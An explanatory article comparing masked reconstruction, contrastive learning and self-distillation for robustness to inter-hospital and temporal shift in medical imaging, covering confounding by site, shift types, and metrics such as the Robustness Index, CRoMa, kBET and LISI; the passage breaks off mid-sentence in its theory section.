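# How masked reconstruction, contrastive learning and self-distillation hold up when data come from another institution or a later period

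## Three pretraining objectives and what changes between institutions

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using targets made from the data themselves. The network, called an encoder, turns each input into a vector of numbers called a representation. A later stage uses a smaller set of labels to train the model for a particular task, such as finding tumours. Researchers mostly use one of three objectives for the unlabelled stage. Masked reconstruction hides part of an input and trains the network to predict the hidden values. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of one sample and dissimilar representations for copies of different samples. Self-distillation trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's. The papers that introduced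 these objectives for images tested them mainly on everyday photographs. Hospitals and laboratories need models that work on data from another institution or a later year, and it is much less clear whether the choice of objective matters for such data.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 slides of stained tissue to train a tumour detector, and hospital A's laboratory stains its slides darker than hospital B's. Hospital A is a cancer centre, so 800 of its slides contain tumour, compared with 200 of hospital B's. A classifier that labelled every dark slide a tumour and every light slide tumour-free would get 1,600 of the 2,000 slides right, an accuracy of 80 per cent, without using any information about the tissue. Hospital A then opens a screening clinic that uses the same laboratory, and only 200 of the clinic's first 1,000 slides contain tumour. The classifier would label all 1,000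 as tumours because they are all dark, and its accuracy would fall to 20 per cent.

Site is a confounder in this example, meaning a variable that affects the input and is also associated with the label in the training data. If each hospital had sent 500 tumours, the stains would still differ, but stain would carry no information about the label, so site would not be a confounder. A hospital's site signature is the pattern that identifies it, here the colour plus any traces the scanner leaves. Pretraining uses no labels, so it cannot learn the signature's association with tumours. But it does affect how much of the signature stays in the representation and how easily a classifier later trained on the confounded labels can exploit it, and both effects could depend on the choice of objective.

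Real proportions can be more lopsided than these. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test set were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 from a third source, iCAD. Every model in the study lost accuracy between institutions.

### Masked reconstruction

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the standard image version, the masked autoencoder (MAE). It cuts an image into square patches, 196 of them for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and removes a random 75 per cent. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it receives only the 49 patches that remain. A small decoder takes the encoder's output, together with placeholder vectors for the missing positions, and outputs pixel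 values. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches alone:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|\,P}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked patches, $P$ the number of pixel values in a patch, $x_i$ the true values and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's output. After pretraining, users discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

Every objective of this kind needs some protection against trivial solutions. The worst is collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation. MAE is at little risk of this. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) explain in *LeJEPA* that the decoder must recover the input from the representation, so the representation has to stay informative. MAE's trivial solution is to fill a gap by extending the colours and lines next to it, which masking most of the image makes hard. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled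 photographs, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 73.5 per cent accuracy after pretraining with 75 per cent of each image masked, and as little as 54.6 per cent with lower masking ratios.

He and colleagues also tried normalising the target by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which raised accuracy after fine-tuning slightly, from 84.9 to 85.4 per cent. On slides, this normalisation removes an even change in a patch's brightness from the target, but not a change in the balance of pink and purple. The brightness change is still present in the patches that the encoder receives.

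### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning begins with views. A view is an altered copy of a sample, and the alterations (augmentations) are usually crops, colour changes and blur, although Balestriero and LeCun also count masking, shifts in time and images of the same thing from another sensor. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out the simplest recipe, SimCLR. From a batch of $N$ images it makes two views each, $2N$ in all. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that to a vector $z$. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. The other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

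$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar candidates. In effect the network has to pick view $j$ out of a line-up.

The formula is a version of InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. Its form has changed little, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still defines it by cosine similarity, a temperature and a set of independent negatives. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that minimising InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared, which measures how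 much one reveals about the other. The bound is $I \geq \log N - L_N$, where $L_N$ is the loss and $N$ is now the number of candidates in the line-up. It does not depend on what kind of information the two views share.

Negatives prevent collapse. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) contrasts this with a plain squared error between representations, which a constant vector would minimize perfectly. Under the SimCLR loss, a constant vector makes all candidates equally similar, so the loss for a batch of $N$ images is $\log(2N-1)$, the same as guessing at random. For the largest batch that Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 images, this is about 9.7.

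Smaller shortcuts remain, and one of them is directly relevant to stain. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone were enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops could use this to solve the task, so they distorted the colours at random. Raising the distortion strength from one eighth to full increased linear-probe accuracy from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent, while a supervised network with the same augmentations got slightly worse. Crops of one slide also share a stain, and when data from two hospitals are pooled, about half of the negatives come from the other hospital, so the network can rule them out by stain alone.

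Contrastive learning therefore depends on augmentation more than MAE does. He and colleagues cite earlier results in which SimCLR lost 28 points of accuracy when cropping was the only augmentation. Their own MAE reached 84.0 per cent after fine-tuning when pretrained without augmentation, 84.9 with random crops, and 84.3 with random crops and colour changes. Replacing MAE with SimCLR, each in its recommended form, therefore also adds random recolouring. On tissue slides, recolouring alters the site signature itself, so any difference between the two methods at a new hospital might come from the recolouring rather than the objective.

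### Self-distillation

Self-distillation also works with views but needs no negatives. In DINO, the version that most medical imaging models descend from, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, cut two large crops and several small ones from each image, and alter colour and sharpness at random. The student network receives all the crops. The teacher, which has the same architecture, receives only the large ones. Each network outputs $K$ scores, and a softmax turns these into a probability distribution over $K$ categories that have no preset meaning:

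$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - c}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad P_s(x') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution for one view and the student's distribution for another, summed over the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{(x,\,x')} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{t,k}(x)\, \log P_{s,k}(x')$$

The first sum runs over every pair made of a large crop $x$ and a different crop $x'$ of either size, and $P_{t,k}$ and $P_{s,k}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category $k$. The student has to give a small corner of an image the same description that the teacher gives the whole. Gradients update only the student. The teacher's weights follow by $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

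The two networks can agree trivially by giving the same output for every image, either with all the probability on one category or with equal shares for every category. Centring blocks the one-category collapse by subtracting $c$, a running average of the teacher's scores, so that no category stays ahead for long, but on its own it pushes the output towards equal shares. Sharpening blocks equal shares by giving the teacher a low temperature (0.04 rising to 0.07, against 0.1 for the student), which concentrates its distribution, but on its own it leads to the one-category collapse. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed in the predicted direction. The slow teacher is just as important. A teacher that copied the student gave 0.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance, whereas the moving average gave 72.8 per cent.

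BYOL, an earlier method that Caron and colleagues built on, uses a squared error instead of cross-entropy and has an additional predictor network on the student's side. Contrastive learning and self-distillation are both called joint embedding methods because they compare representations of views rather than rebuild the input. The devices that prevent collapse are heuristics, and newer work tries to do without them. Balestriero and LeCun drop the teacher and instead force the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with the same spread in every direction.

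### Hybrids

Many of the models in current use do not fit any one of these descriptions. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, kept DINO's loss between views and added a second one for masked patches. The student receives a view with some patches masked, the teacher receives the same view whole, and the student must match the teacher's output at each masked position:

$$L_{\text{MIM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, P_t(u_i)^{\top} \log P_s(\hat{u}_i)$$

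$N$ is the number of patches, $u_i$ is a patch, $\hat{u}_i$ is the same position in the masked view, and $m_i$ is 1 where there is a mask and 0 elsewhere. As in MAE, the task is to fill in the blanks, but the model predicts a point in latent space (the space of the encoder's internal vectors) instead of a block of pixels.

*DINOv2* (2023) combines both iBOT losses with a different centring method and the KoLeo term, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance from sample $i$ to its nearest neighbour in the batch. The term falls as neighbours move apart. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) observes that this amounts to an explicit use of negative samples, so a model usually classed as self-distillation also has a contrastive component. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scales the DINOv2 recipe to seven billion parameters and adds Gram anchoring,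 a training phase that keeps patch-level features from degrading in long runs.

I-JEPA, introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), is closer to MAE. Its encoder receives one large block of an image, and a predictor network estimates the representations of four smaller target blocks. Any part of the large block that overlaps a target is removed first. A moving-average teacher computes the target representations from the whole image, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target representations. I-JEPA uses no negatives and no hand-made augmentations such as recolouring. It counts as joint embedding in the broad sense because it compares representations, but the paper reserves that name for methods that train for invariance between augmented views.

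These mixtures make it hard to credit a result to an objective. If DINOv2 beats MAE at a new hospital, the cause could be its loss between views, its masked loss, its KoLeo term, its augmentations or its training images. *DINOv2* reports ablations that give a sense of the relative sizes of some of these effects. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, removing the masked loss lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing KoLeo lowered it by 2.2. Replacing the curated training images with the same number of uncurated ones lowered it by 14.5. These results are for photographs rather than slides, but the last gap is large enough to justify distrusting comparisons in which both the training data and the loss differ. The smaller DINOv2 models are also harder to classify by objective because they were distilled from the largest one with masking turned off, so they were not trained to predict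 missing patches.

Changing the pretraining target can require changing the masks too. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as the main conceptual difference between MAE and I-JEPA. To test the effect of the target alone, Lowe and colleagues added a moving-average teacher to MAE and replaced the pixels with one of the teacher's hidden layers. Accuracy fell, and the model collapsed when the target came from the fourth layer or later. The same targets became trainable when they changed the masks from scattered patches to large blocks. Comparing targets with the masks held fixed may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. They also found and fixed five bugs in I-JEPA's masking code, so two studies that report using I-JEPA may have run different procedures.

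### What differs between two institutions

The two hospitals in the opening example differ in stain, scanner and share of tumours. Real hospitals differ in more than these, and the differences do not all affect a model in the same way. Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the patient's actual tissue, which nobody observes directly. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses these three variables to distinguish five types of shift by which probability changes between sites. The table follows that scheme and adds a row for measurement policy, which matters most in patient records.

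| Kind of shift | Example | Input | Label distribution | Relation between input and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Another stain, scanner or protocol | Changes | Same | Often assumed the same |
| Measurement policy | A blood test for everyone, or only on suspicion | Changes | Same | Can change |
| Annotation or coding policy | Another grading scale | Same | Usually changes | Changes |
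| Patient mix | Older patients | Changes | Often changes | Same in the pure case |
| Prevalence | More tumour referrals | Changes in proportion | Changes | Changes, by Bayes' rule |
| Manifestation | The disease alters the tissue differently | Changes | Same | Usually changes |

Acquisition shift alters how tissue becomes an image. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it as a change in the function that maps the hidden state $Z$ to the input. Many authors treat it as covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does so, and adds that self-supervised representations reduce sensitivity to such shifts because they learn invariant features. However, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed only if the same pixels mean the same thing under both scanners, and a shade that marks dense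 nuclei in hospital B's pale slides may be ordinary background in hospital A's dark ones. An encoder also becomes invariant only to changes that its training imposed or happened to discourage.

No representation can correct for a difference in coding policy. Two centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees, so the same image gets different labels. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, there is no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, other than tedious recalibration or partial relabelling. If this is why a model fails at a held-out site (an institution whose data serve only for testing), changing the pretraining objective will not help. Differences in measurement policy are subtler. At a hospital that orders a blood test only when doctors suspect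 disease, the mere presence of a result in the record is evidence of disease, but not at a hospital that tests every patient.

A change in prevalence changes the correct prediction even when tumours look the same at both hospitals. If a cell pattern is three times as frequent in tumour slides as in normal ones, seeing it triples the odds of tumour. At hospital A, where the odds before anyone looks at a slide are 4 to 1, the pattern raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. At hospital B, where the odds start at 1 to 4, it raises them to only 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A model that had learned everything about the pattern at A would still overestimate the probability of tumour at B. Rescaling its outputs usually fixes this, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that the fix assumes no other shift is present, and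 that corrections for acquisition shift fail when prevalence has changed. A new scanner and a new case mix can also affect a model's outputs in similar ways, which makes the cause hard to identify from the outputs alone.

A hospital's later data differ from its earlier data for the same reasons that data differ between hospitals. The hospital may replace a scanner, revise its codes or start to receive a different patient population. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a new disease in a pandemic.

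In practice the shifts occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tested skin-condition models from US clinics on images from Australia and New Zealand, and listed differences in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season. A single accuracy figure from such a test is evidence about whether a model transfers, but it is weak evidence about why one objective transferred better than another, because it doesn't separate the effects of the different shifts.

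### Frozen features, linear probing and fine-tuning

The ranking of objectives depends on how experimenters use the encoder after pretraining. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers keep the encoder's weights fixed and use it only to supply features. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on those features with labelled examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training and gives each new input the majority label among the stored examples with the most similar features. Fine-tuning continues to train all of the encoder, or only its last few layers, on the labelled task.

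*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports ImageNet linear-probe accuracies of 81.0 per cent for iBOT, 77.5 for I-JEPA and 76.0 for MAE, all using vision transformers of the same size (ViT-Large). After full fine-tuning, the order of iBOT and MAE reverses, with Zhou and colleagues reporting 84.8 per cent for iBOT and He and colleagues 85.9 for MAE. The recipes differ between papers, so the exact gaps mean little, but He and colleagues found the same reversal in their own comparison of MAE with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. MoCo v3 had the better linear probe, but MAE moved ahead once they tuned one of the encoder's 24 blocks, which raised its accuracy from 73.5 to 81.0 per cent. They interpret this to mean that MAE's features are strong but not linear, so a single flat boundary cannot separate the classes. Rankings can also differ between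 two protocols that both keep the encoder frozen. In the tests of Caron and colleagues on a small transformer, the contrastive MoCo v2 scored higher than BYOL with a linear probe (72.7 against 71.4 per cent) but lower with nearest neighbours (64.4 against 66.6).

A probe measures what is easy to read out of a representation, which can include several kinds of information. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their encoder on recordings of 251 speakers and then fitted two linear classifiers to the same frozen features. One identified the speech sound with 64.6 per cent accuracy and the other identified the speaker with 97.4 per cent. A small non-linear classifier raised the speech-sound figure to 72.5 per cent, so the features contained some speech-sound information that the linear classifier could not extract. A classifier that identified hospitals instead of speakers would be a site probe.

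In the opening example of two hospitals, the effect of the confounded labels depends on whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. A linear probe can only reweight the features that a frozen encoder provides. If stain is easy to read from those features and tumour structure is not, the probe will rely on stain. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder, which may make non-linearly encoded tumour structure easier to use, or may strengthen the stain cue, since using it lowers the training loss. *Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026) compared MAE, DINOv3 and I-JEPA on medical images with frozen encoders, so that differences would reflect pretraining alone. This is a sensible control, but it disadvantages MAE, which Lowe and colleagues consider unusable without fine-tuning. MAE came last on all eight ultrasound tasks by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases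 above negative ones. On tissue slides, it came second to DINOv3 in four of five tasks, with I-JEPA last. A hospital that plans to fine-tune can learn little about MAE from either ranking.

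## How dependence on site is measured

A hospital considering a model needs to know how accurate the model will be on that hospital's patients. The closest available estimate is accuracy at a held-out site. Many studies also report how much lower this external accuracy is than internal accuracy, which is measured on new patients from the training hospitals. Site probes and neighbourhood metrics measure the representation itself, so researchers can compute them before training a model for a particular diagnosis.

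### External accuracy and the accuracy drop

Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose on external data can favour the worse model. Suppose model A gets 94 per cent of internal cases and 86 per cent of external cases right, while model B gets 80 and 77 per cent. B would rank as more robust because it drops by 3 points and A by 8, even though B makes 23 errors per 100 patients at the new hospital and A makes 14. The drop is small for weak models because they have little accuracy to lose, and it is zero for a model that guesses at random.

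Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy does not solve this. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) give the example of a two-class task, where chance is 50 per cent. A model that falls from 60 to 50 per cent and one that falls from 95 to 79.2 per cent both lose about 17 per cent of their accuracy, but the first loses all of its accuracy above chance and the second only about 35 per cent. Grisi and colleagues therefore divide by the starting accuracy above chance. This is fairer to strong models, but it still measures something different from external accuracy. In a two-class task, model A would lose 8 of its 44 points above chance (18 per cent) and model B 3 of its 30 (10 per cent), so B would still look better.

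A large drop is still a useful warning that the internal figure was misleading, although the new hospital's tumours may be harder to recognise. One way to check is to train a model on that hospital's own data. If that model also reaches only 86 per cent there, A's drop is more likely due to hard cases than to a failure to transfer. The choice of held-out site also matters, because a hospital that uses the same scanner and laboratory protocol as a training hospital is an easy test.

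### Site probes

Site probes use frozen representations to predict which hospital an image came from, and they are usually accurate on tissue images. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reported accuracies of 88 to 98 per cent in its 2026 announcement of PathoROB, a robustness benchmark for pathology models.

Some of a probe's accuracy may be unrelated to stain or scanner. In the opening example, a probe that could detect only tumour would assign every tumour slide to hospital A and every other slide to hospital B, and be right 80 per cent of the time. Evaluators can prevent this by taking the same mix of diagnoses from every hospital. Software cuts each slide into small squares called tiles, and evaluators also need to keep all the tiles from one slide together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe may recognise the slide instead of the hospital.

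A linear probe can miss information that a non-linear classifier would find, so poor accuracy does not prove that the site signature is absent. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) applied several detectors to medical image representations and found that demographic information was consistently detectable, but that its form varied between datasets and attributes. A single detector could therefore miss it.

The larger limitation of a probe is that it doesn't measure how prominent site information is relative to the biology, only whether it is present. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two hospitals, by giving each tile the majority label of its nearest neighbours. This identified the hospital with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy and tumour status with 93 to 99 per cent. Every encoder represented both, so it is more informative to measure which of the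 two determines similarity when they conflict.

### The Robustness Index

Neighbourhood metrics address that question by taking one sample, finding the samples with the most similar representations, and counting what they have in common with it. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index as a ratio of two such counts:

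$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[c_j = c_i]}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of tile $i$, $y$ is the biological class, $c$ is the medical centre, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value above 1 means that neighbours share the tile's class more often than its centre, which De Jong and colleagues take to mean that biology dominates. They used $k = 50$.

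Neighbours that share both class and centre count on both sides of the ratio and pull it towards 1. The later version, which PathoROB uses, leaves them out. It also leaves out neighbours that share neither. Two kinds remain: SO neighbours have the same biology and another site, and OS neighbours have other biology and the same site. The index is the proportion of SO among them:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\mathrm{SO}_i + \mathrm{OS}_i)}$$

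It runs from 0, where site dominates, to 1, where biology does. Suppose that a tile has these 11 nearest neighbours:

| | Same site | Other site |
|---|---|---|
| Same biology | 5 | 3 |
| Other biology | 2 | 1 |

The later index for this neighbourhood is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The 2025 version gives (5 + 3)/(5 + 2) ≈ 1.14. For a whole dataset, both versions add up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

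The two versions are easy to confuse because they share a name. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), for example, cites the threshold of 1.0 from the first version and, in the next paragraph, a range of 0.463 to 0.877 from the second. A value of 0.877 would mean that site dominates on the first scale, but on the second it means that 88 per cent of the informative neighbours share the biology. The PathoROB version is in current use, for example in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), but even two studies that use the ratio may not be comparable. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) computed it with 25 neighbours instead of 50.

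Both scales also depend on the make-up of the dataset. Even in an ideal representation, some neighbours will share the site by chance, so the ratio would stay finite, although De Jong and colleagues write that it would go to infinity. If five hospitals contribute equally to every class, and a representation sorted tiles perfectly by class but carried no information about site, a fifth of each tile's neighbours would still come from the same hospital and the ratio would be about 5. With two hospitals it would be about 2. On the 0 to 1 scale the ideal is always 1, but the neutral point depends on the numbers of classes and sites. One PathoROB dataset has six tissue classes from three sites in equal numbers. For any tile, about 2/18 of the others are SO and 5/18 are OS, so a representation of pure noise would score 2/7, or 0.29, compared with 0.5 on a dataset with two classes and two sites.

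### CRoMa

Grisi and colleagues make three criticisms of the later index and propose a replacement, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each sample it finds the $m$ nearest SO neighbours and the $m$ nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and compares their mean distances:

$$\mathrm{CRoMa}_m(i) = \frac{d_m^{\mathrm{OS}}(i) - d_m^{\mathrm{SO}}(i)}{d_m^{\mathrm{OS}}(i) + d_m^{\mathrm{SO}}(i)}$$

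The distance is one minus cosine similarity, $m$ is 5, and other samples from the same slide do not count as neighbours. If a sample's SO neighbours are at a mean distance of 0.2 and its OS neighbours at 0.3, its margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that samples with the same biology from other sites are closer than samples with other biology from the same site. An encoder's score is the median margin over all samples.

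One criticism of the index is that it ignores how far away the neighbours are. Two encoders with the same counts get the same score even if the SO neighbours are much closer in one and the OS neighbours much closer in the other. But when Grisi and colleagues weighted the counts by distance, no encoder's score on Camelyon changed by more than 0.07, and the ranking of encoders hardly changed.

The index also gives no score per sample, so it cannot show whether failures are concentrated in a vulnerable subset. CRoMa can, because it gives each tile a margin. Two encoders had the same median margin on Camelyon, 0.20, but 13 per cent of tiles had a margin of zero or below in one and 22 per cent in the other. In all 20 encoders, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative mean margin.

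The remaining criticism is that the index omits any tile with no SO or OS neighbour among its $k$ nearest. On Camelyon only 10 to 46 per cent of tiles contributed, depending on the encoder, so the index compared encoders on different subsets of the data. The cause is how PathoROB sets $k$. It finds the value that best predicts the biological class for each encoder and then takes the median, which was 11 on Camelyon. Most of a tile's close neighbours there share both its class and its hospital, and the nearest SO or OS neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest overall. The problem was smaller on the other two tile datasets, where $k$ was 61 and 71 and at least 67 per cent of samples contributed.

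The choice of metric affected the ranking of encoders less than these criticisms suggest. On Camelyon, CRoMa and the index ranked encoders in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation between CRoMa and the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour site probe was −0.94, so the margin tended to be lower when the hospital was easier to identify. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the probe is also a neighbourhood measure. Still, a researcher who wants only a ranking loses little by using the simplest tool.

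CRoMa requires site labels, and a label such as "hospital A" does not separate the effects of stain, scanner and tissue preparation. CRoMa is also sensitive to the number of candidates of each kind. In the dataset with six classes and three sites, a tile has about 1,000 SO candidates and 2,500 OS candidates, and the nearest five in a larger group will tend to be closer.

### kBET and LISI

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells face the same problem, which they call batch effects, and their metrics are older. *A test metric for assessing single-cell RNA-seq batch correction* (Büttner, Miao and colleagues, 2018) introduced kBET, the k-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test. It picks cells at random and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the mix of batches around each one matches the mix in the whole dataset. Suppose two laboratories contributed equally and a neighbourhood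 of 50 cells contains 40 from one and 10 from the other. The expected split is 25 and 25, so the statistic is 15²/25 + 15²/25 = 18. This is far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the neighbourhood is well mixed. The kBET score is the proportion of neighbourhoods in which this happens, so a low score means the batches are well mixed. The score depends on neighbourhood size, because the test has little power in small neighbourhoods and very large ones start to resemble the whole dataset.

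The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) measures the diversity of a neighbourhood as $1/\sum_b p_b^2$, where $p_b$ is the share of cells from batch $b$. A neighbourhood with 40 cells from one batch and 10 from another scores 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47, or about one and a half batches out of a possible 2. Researchers call the score iLISI when they apply it to batches, where high values are good, and cLISI when they apply it to cell types, where a value near 1 is best.

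Büttner and colleagues point out that a correction could remove the batch effect completely by setting every sample to the same constant, but this would also remove the biology. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, therefore gave batch removal 40 per cent of the overall score and conservation of biology 60 per cent. They also ran kBET separately for each cell type, so that differences in the proportions of cell types between laboratories would not be mistaken for batch effects. In lung data, some methods that mixed batches well also merged airway cells with cells from deeper tissue, which have different functions. A mixing score cannot distinguish that loss from a successful correction.

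### When a decodable site does harm

Metrics computed on a representation don't measure harm directly. A representation can encode the hospital perfectly without affecting any diagnosis, as long as the classifier trained on it gives that information no weight. Whether the classifier uses the information depends largely on how strongly site and label are correlated in the training data. In the opening example, a classifier that recognises the stain can fit the training data better by raising the odds of tumour sixteenfold for hospital A's slides relative to hospital B's. At A's screening clinic, where tumours are as rare as at B, this makes the starting odds sixteen times too high.

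BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. Balanced labels make such errors less likely but do not prevent every problem. De Jong and colleagues argue that the directions in the representation that encode the centre are probably not independent of those that encode biology. If so, an unfamiliar stain could shift the features that a classifier uses to detect tumours.

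Studies of chest X-ray models show that a model can encode a patient characteristic but barely use it in its predictions. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), probes recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but sex contributed less than 0.001 to the prediction of medical findings. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.774, but the predictions depended on it more. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), however, links the encoding of such characteristics to performance gaps between patient groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues considered it unclear how to establish whether a model uses what it encodes.

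De Jong and colleagues measured dependence on site by examining errors. They took tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier had mislabelled and checked which centres supplied the neighbours that voted for the wrong class. With five centres per class, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre by chance. For one model, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify tiles that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their centre, but this is weaker evidence, since ambiguous tiles would be difficult for both classifiers.

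PathoROB includes a more controlled test, which varies the correlation between site and label in the training data. Cramér's V measures this correlation on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (site determines the label), and is 0.6 in the opening example. The amount of training data and the totals for each class and site stay fixed, and the test data are balanced, so a fall in accuracy at familiar sites is good evidence that the classifier relies on site. Grisi and colleagues ran this test on linear probes for their 20 encoders. Encoders with higher CRoMa lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were lower at held-out sites, from 0.64 to 0.85, because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images.

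## Theory: predicting the input or predicting a representation

Site probes and neighbourhood metrics can only describe an existing encoder. Several groups have tried to predict which features an encoder will keep, given its objective and training data. They compare objectives that rebuild the input, such as MAE, with joint embedding. To get exact answers, they mostly study linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs and which are far simpler than a vision transformer. The most relevant result favours joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong, but it assumes a kind of variation that differs from a site signature in important ways.

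### Pixel variance and predictability

An autoencoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A linear autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error by keeping the directions in which pixels vary most across the dataset. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argued that these directions are poor for recognising objects. They trained classifiers on small photographs after removing either the low-variance or the high-variance directions. A classifier reached 45 per cent accuracy using only the top directions, which explain 90 per cent of the pixel variance, and 55 per cent using only the bottom directions, which explain 20 per cent.

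Non-linear autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the others far more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun suggest this is one reason why MAE, whose accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, needs such long training. The useful features also have little effect on the reconstruction loss. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50 to almost 90 per cent, depending on whether a classification loss had guided their training.

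The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds, so it may not apply to tissue slides. But a change of stain alters every pixel of a slide, so it probably accounts for much of the pixel variance in data pooled from two hospitals. If so, an autoencoder would learn the stain early.

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) analyses what changes when a network predicts a representation instead of the input. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family that includes I-JEPA, but the paper uses the term for self-distillation in general. The networks it studies receive an input $x$, such as the visible part of an image, and predict either a related input $y$, such as the hidden part, or the representation of $y$. Each feature is described by two numbers, the covariance $\lambda$ between its values in $x$ and $y$ and the regression coefficient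 $\rho = \lambda/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance in $x$. The covariance is large for features that vary a lot, while $\rho$ is close to 1 for any feature that has nearly the same value in both inputs, however little it varies.

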